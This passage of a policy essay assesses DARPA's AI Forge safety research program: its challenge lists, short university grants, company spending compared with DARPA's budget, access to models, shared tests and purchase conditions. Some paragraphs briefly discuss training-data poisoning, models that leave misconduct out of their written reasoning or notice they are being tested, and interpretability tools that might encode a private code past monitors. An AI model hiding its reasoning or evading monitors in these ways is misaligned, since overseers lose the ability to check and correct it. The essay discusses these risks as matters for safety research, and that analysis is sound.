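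The front page also showed a second list, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth research area, assurance. Some of the differences are rearrangements of the first list. One of the two assurance challenges is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which the first list had put under interpretability. The other is to keep justifying trust in a system as its mission and conditions change, and the first list also had a challenge on evidence for such trust.

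Interpretability went from five challenges to two, which cover predicting failures and establishing their causes. A team working on patterns A and B would still fit. But the first list's challenges on automating explanations and on benchmarks for robustness no longer have their own headings, so a university that prepared a proposal on either may have to reframe it.

These revisions cannot yet reflect anything learned from the program. A 12-month project that started after August 2026 will not finish until the second half of 2027, and DARPA should have revised the list at least once more by then.

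### Steering the AI community

In its first report, DARPA writes that attention to security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security also needs. The idea is for university teams to take on problems too risky for companies, solve enough of each to show that it is tractable, and so persuade companies to invest in the rest.

DARPA says the response from universities "validates the urgent, nationwide demand" for the program, but the response is weak evidence that anyone has changed research direction. Replying took a university little effort and might lead to funding. The request asked for past achievements and existing facilities and partnerships. CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* asked the university's staff for relevant expertise and "past performance" to put in its reply. Nearly 130 replies of this kind show that many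 universities already have work they can describe as interpretability, control or robustness.

On one reading of the Swedish study, a call for proposals might itself change what researchers work on. If so, AI Forge has made poor use of its call by allowing each university only one abstract. With 129 institutions, it can receive at most about 129 abstracts in a cycle, whereas Britain's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications. Some universities will presumably hold internal contests, which would get more people to write something. The limit saves reviewers a lot of reading, but it favours the group on each campus with the longest record.

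### Who set the agenda?

The White House chose the three original subjects before the workshop. The companies and agencies then agreed on the questions under each, and DARPA, NSF and NIST's centre wrote them up after talking further with the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA's account of the workshop doesn't mention universities, although they are to do the work. The chip managers in Fuchs's study consulted leading scientists as well as the military.

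Companies have reasons besides safety to take part. DARPA offers them national security credibility, influence over how people verify AI systems, and the "brainpower" of university researchers on shared problems. Their representatives may also read the universities' replies to the request for information, which could help the companies find people to hire.

This arrangement might help AI Forge get industry to adopt its research, which is the test of steering that earlier safety programs did worst on. A company that helped write a question is more likely to read the answer, and an open licence lets it use the answer for free. But a list that eight competitors can all accept probably leaves out questions whose answers might embarrass one of them or justify regulation. And if the companies wanted the research anyway, the program has helped them without steering them.

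DARPA's defence is that companies neglect the challenges because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Anthropic already employs a team to study its models' internal workings. The challenge on poisoned training data mentions attacks that need only a small, constant number of files, which Anthropic had already helped to demonstrate. Companies have less reason to work out how to run AI securely on old military equipment, or what evidence a certifying official should accept before soldiers use an AI system.

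AI Forge is therefore most likely to add work where military needs are most specialized, and that work may do the least for AI safety in general. There are exceptions, such as a credible way to certify that a model resists attack. Any hospital or power company could use one, but no company has much incentive to develop a test that its own model might fail. In 2025, Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed the Action Plan's recommendation but asked for research that industry neglects, such as work on how several AI agents interact. The first list had a challenge on defending groups of agents, but the second has no separate heading for it.

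### Can one-year projects build a field?

Short projects have some advantages. A team that starts AI Forge with the wrong kind of model loses at most a year, whereas GARD held its teams to one plan for four years. The council can also try more ideas for the same money, and a losing university can compete again in a later cycle if its idea fits the new challenges.

Professors may not mind the short grant term much. According to the formula from Myers and Tham's survey, a one-year grant of $1.5 million is worth about as much to a professor as a five-year grant of $1 million.

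At $100,000 each, $1.5 million would pay 15 doctoral students for a year, but a doctorate takes about five years. So a professor cannot safely recruit a new student on a 12-month award, and will mostly assign people who are already in the laboratory and know the subject. The lead researcher has to spend only 20% of their time on the project. Under these terms, a group can easily add an AI Forge project to its existing work but would find it hard to reorganise around one.

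A student who starts a doctorate in interpretability in 2026 can expect the AI Forge list to be revised about ten times before they finish. ARPA's original computing office, by contrast, could support its students until they completed their doctorates.

Short cycles suited speech recognition, but successive tests in that field shared a measure, word error rate. AI Forge could similarly keep a common test for several cycles while changing the models and attacks within it, as TrojAI did. Researchers could then organise their work around a test that outlasted their one-year awards. NIST has decades of experience running such tests.

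Eligibility rules also limit who can take part. Project leaders and co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and foreign researchers in any other role need approval before the pitch stage. Many people who might move into the field from physics or mathematics hold student or work visas.

### Military needs and safety aims

The Pentagon and people who worry about AI safety both dislike systems that fail unpredictably. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls unpredictability "unacceptable" in systems that guide defence or intelligence operations. The trade publication Breaking Defense notes that language models often state falsehoods unpredictably, which makes them hard to trust even when the stakes are lower.

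Much of the research would be the same whoever paid for it. A method for finding out why a model flags ships could also be used to find out why another model rejects loan applications. Military users may be better customers for this research than consumers are, because enemies will look for flaws in their systems and officials can refuse to certify a system without evidence.

The case against relies mostly on DARPA's description of what the military needs. DARPA repeatedly judges a system by whether it follows the operator's intent, so a system that selects the targets its operator wants passes even if the order is unlawful. That standard is close to the one held by people who mainly fear AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, but it does little for those who mainly fear what people will do with AI systems that obey. Military lawyers and commanders are supposed to prevent unlawful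 orders, and a weapon that ignored its operator would hardly be better. Still, research that makes systems obey more dependably increases the reliance on those lawyers and commanders.

Speed is a second source of conflict. DARPA writes that national security needs AI that can act "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight". In a challenge on systems that keep learning while in use, DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make such systems secure. A safety researcher might reasonably want to debate that position first, since a model that keeps learning can come to behave differently from the version evaluators tested.

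Better reliability can also increase harm if it leads to much more use. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 1 of every 100 decisions, and officers trust it with 1,000 decisions a year. It makes 10 serious errors a year. If researchers cut the rate to 1 in 1,000 and officers then trust it with 50,000 decisions a year, it makes 50. The White House expects more use, since it funded the research because it believed unpredictability holds back AI in national security. DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* reports that DARPA is broadening its work beyond long-term research to include getting AI into operation faster.

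Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the military would do without the research. If it would wait for reliable systems, the research could lead to uses of AI that might otherwise not happen. If it would deploy AI anyway, under pressure from rivals, more reliable systems mean fewer deaths. Deployment anyway seems more likely because the pressure looks strong, but nobody has measured it, and the answer probably differs between sorting maintenance records and choosing targets.

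AI Forge projects count as fundamental research, and open licences should let civilian researchers use the results, so secrecy is less of a problem during the projects than one might expect from a defence agency. Later projects might be more restricted, since DARPA asked universities whether they could handle classified work. Secrecy is a greater risk after a project ends, because an open licence covers the team's code and methods but does not oblige an agency to disclose what it finds when it uses them on its own systems. An agency that finds a dangerous flaw in a commercial model with millions of other users may have reasons not to disclose it.

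## Reaching research inside the frontier companies

AI Forge needs companies to lend universities their models. In the 1960s, ARPA's computing office, which by 1970 paid for most of the Defense Department's basic research in computing, could make universities join a network by refusing to buy them new computers. A DARPA manager today has nothing like that to withhold from a frontier company.

### How far companies outspend DARPA

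DARPA had $4.79 billion for fiscal 2026 and requested $5.04 billion for 2027, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) from the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name. Only a small part of this pays for AI research. NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, lists $323.9 million for AI at DARPA in 2025 and a request for $241.8 million in 2026. That request is about 5% of DARPA's 2026 budget and 9% of the $2.8 billion that all federal agencies requested for AI research.

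These figures may be too low. NITRD notes that agencies tend to spend more on computing research than they request. DARPA also reports no AI work under other headings, although it requested $1 billion for electronics and $196 million for cybersecurity. Some of that surely concerns AI. A generous upper estimate is $1.47 billion, DARPA's total request for computing research.

Anthropic took in almost $17.0 billion from July to September 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, of which $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching donations. The remaining $15.5 billion is equivalent to about $62 billion a year. Much of this spending pays for answering customers' requests, so the table uses three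 possible shares for research.

| Research as a share of Anthropic's costs | Research spending per year | Multiple of DARPA's AI request | Multiple of DARPA's whole computing request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.2 billion | 26 | 4 |
| 25% | $15.5 billion | 64 | 11 |
| 50% | $31.0 billion | 128 | 21 |

These ratios are for one company, and adding OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others would raise them all. But Anthropic's costs were unusually high that quarter because it spent $5.0 billion on computing at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. I can't improve on the table's estimates. One company probably spends tens of times as much as DARPA on AI research, though the true ratio could be as low as 4 or above 100.

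Publicly funded safety programs are smaller still. Six AI Forge awards of $3 million each would cost as much as Anthropic spends in about two and a half hours. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 178 times DARPA's 2027 budget request, though the commitments run for about two decades.

### Access to models and computing

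A public funder can give outside researchers some of what companies have. It can pay for open models, whose weights anyone can download, so that a university group can switch parts of them on and off. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, reports that the Allen Institute for AI is building open models for science with $75 million from the NSF and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. Since 2024, the NSF has also run a pilot that gives researchers computing time and data.

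The open models are unlikely to match the frontier because their $152 million in funding is less than Anthropic spends in a day. This matters because some safety problems grow with capability. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers with a weaker open model may not be able to study that ability.

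Companies can also give outsiders access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment staff. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track agreed measures. They would have much closer access than most university researchers get, but their job would be inspection, which leaves little time for a five-year research question. Anthropic could also end the arrangement.

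The Pentagon may soon have more computing power of its own. It requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure in 2027, according to the news site Defence Blog. Reserving 1% of that for university safety research would provide $42 million, more than twice the cost of those six AI Forge awards. But the request depends entirely on Congress passing a special budget bill, and the program had no money in either of the two previous years.

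### Tests that companies report

A test can influence a company that takes no public money if customers or rivals care about the score. AT&T and others took part in DARPA's speech tests without being its contractors. Frontier companies already publish some unflattering safety results. According to Lindsey, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's was.

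But each company mostly chooses its own tests, so results from OpenAI and Anthropic do not establish whose models are easier to monitor. One job of the government's AI testing centre at NIST is to make voluntary agreements with companies, so it could run the same test on every company's models, though a company that expected a bad score could decline.

A popular score can also change training for the worse. Suppose a test counts how often a monitor finds signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning. A company can lower the count by training the model to behave better or by training it to leave the misconduct out of what it writes. To tell the difference, the testers would need cases where they already knew what the model had done.

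### Conditions on government purchases

The government can make safety a condition of its purchases. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the House Science Committee, developers can meet the neutrality requirement by releasing information such as their evaluations. Those principles have little to do with safety research, but a similar order could require developers to publish their results on a common robustness test.

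The Orange Book failed partly because the military market was too small, and that problem is worse now. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A year later, Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day, so the contract's maximum value equaled little more than one day's revenue.

Government buyers may also use their purchasing power to press for fewer safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and was willing to lose the government's business over it. Anthropic sued after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk.

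### People and working methods

Researchers take their ideas about which problems matter with them when they change jobs. Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. When OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. DARPA's managers serve short terms and regularly leave for other jobs, so they could likewise take a research agenda into a company.

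Agencies struggle to compete with company salaries, and moves between agencies and companies create conflicts of interest, like the one that led Matt Clifford to resign from ARIA. A manager who hopes to work for a frontier company next has a reason to avoid research that might embarrass it.

An agency can sometimes persuade companies to adopt a neglected method by showing that it works. Formal verification depended on public money for decades before Anthropic used it on software libraries. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page now lists that work beside a project on "provable inference" (inference means running a trained model). But HACMS had won few commercial users before AI made proofs easy to produce, so a manager who relies on this approach may have to wait much longer than a program lasts.

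### How companies choose their safety research

Companies usually set their own safety goals and judge whether they have met them. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological safeguards, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The company removed the goal from its roadmap 13 days later. The target was specific and Anthropic published the outcome, which is more than many government programs do, but nobody outside the company had to agree that this was the right goal.

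In December 2026, Lindsey announced a larger change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. It now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misconduct that does not appear in a model's written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey says the team changed because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because investigators need to explain real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult.

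Money may have added to the pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had just returned to an operating loss. But Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's research on whether Claude can tell it is being tested had influenced his thinking, so one company's results helped steer another's research without a program manager.

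### Should outside funders fill the gap?

Two of the best-equipped teams in the world have turned away from trying to explain models fully, partly because it was so hard. A university with older models and fewer computers is unlikely to succeed quickly where they did not, and OpenAI's interest in Goodfire suggests that private funders have not abandoned the subject. But an 18-month horizon would have ruled out most of the neural network research that CIFAR supported. A public funder could reasonably give a few groups small, long grants to explain small models as completely as possible.

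A larger share of the money should probably go to checking the tools that companies now use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool used at Anthropic. It starts with an activation h, a list of numbers that records a model's internal state at one point. One copy of the model turns h into a written description, and another copy turns the description back into a list of numbers, ĥ. Training rewards them for making ĥ close to h. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested without mentioning this in its output.

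The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which "a letter about shipping" meant something else, and still reconstruct h well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their main findings by other methods. But Lindsey writes that monitors based on such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

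Outside researchers could study when the descriptions mislead people. They would not need a company's permission, because Anthropic has released the training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models. The results might not hold for Claude, but Anthropic could rerun the tests itself.

### Would companies do the research anyway?

If companies already have strong reasons to make AI safe, public programs may only replace money that the companies would have spent anyway. Anthropic, for example, needs interpretability to investigate its own models' misconduct. It is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

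The objection is convincing for research that improves a product. A method that raised Anthropic's revenue by only 0.1% would bring in about $17 million a quarter, more than 11 times the first-cycle cap on an AI Forge project, so the company would hardly need a grant to develop it.

It is less convincing for research with no such return. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from the most ambitious explanations, and Nanda's team chooses problems partly by its comparative advantage, which leaves other problems to outsiders. No company is well placed to run a trusted comparison of its rivals' models. This is evidence about companies' priorities, not about how much they spend on each problem. An agency should check what the companies are doing before it funds a subject, as Dalrymple did before cancelling his machine-learning award.

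A manager also has to consider whether safety research will speed up AI development. Finding out why a coding agent failed makes it safer and easier to sell. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, then spread through the industry because it made chatbots far more useful. Companies adopt such methods most readily, but by speeding up development, the methods may also leave less time to solve other safety problems. DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* highlights the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built systems that find and repair software flaws and released those systems to everyone. Defenders can use the systems to find and repair flaws, but attackers can also use them to find flaws to exploit.

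One practical test is whether a project would be worth funding if it added nothing to a company's sales. Work on certifying that a model resists attack would usually pass. Work on making coding agents more dependable might not, even if its safety benefits were larger, because a company would probably pay for it.

### Changes of government and quarrels with suppliers

A new government can change the purpose of a public program, a risk that companies' own research mostly avoids. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new tasks, including evaluating national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center continued to test models, so work that fitted the new mission could survive. The AI Action Plan also recommended removing references to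 misinformation from NIST's guidance on AI risks, which put research on that subject at greater risk than research on robustness.

Budgets can change quickly even when AI is in favour. GovExec (2026) reports that the administration's 2027 proposal largely spared AI research. But the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) shows that the proposal would cut the Pentagon's applied research by $1.07 billion, to $6.09 billion. The Army had three budget lines for AI and machine-learning research in 2026, worth $68 million in total, and the Department of War's 2027 request includes no money for any of them. The Army may have moved some of the work to other headings, but a professor partway through training a doctoral student would need to know which work was moved.

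AI Forge is exposed to budget cuts at its partner, the NSF, and to disputes between the government and the companies it relies on. The NSF had an estimated $549 million for AI research in 2025, and the administration requested $412 million for 2026. In February 2026, a university team that had built its experiments around Claude could have lost the access it had through a federal program because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance that did not involve the team.

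Managers can limit the damage by testing each method on models from several companies, including at least one open model, and by publishing code and data every few months instead of at the end. Other laboratories can then keep using their copies of a shared test even if a later government stops paying for it.
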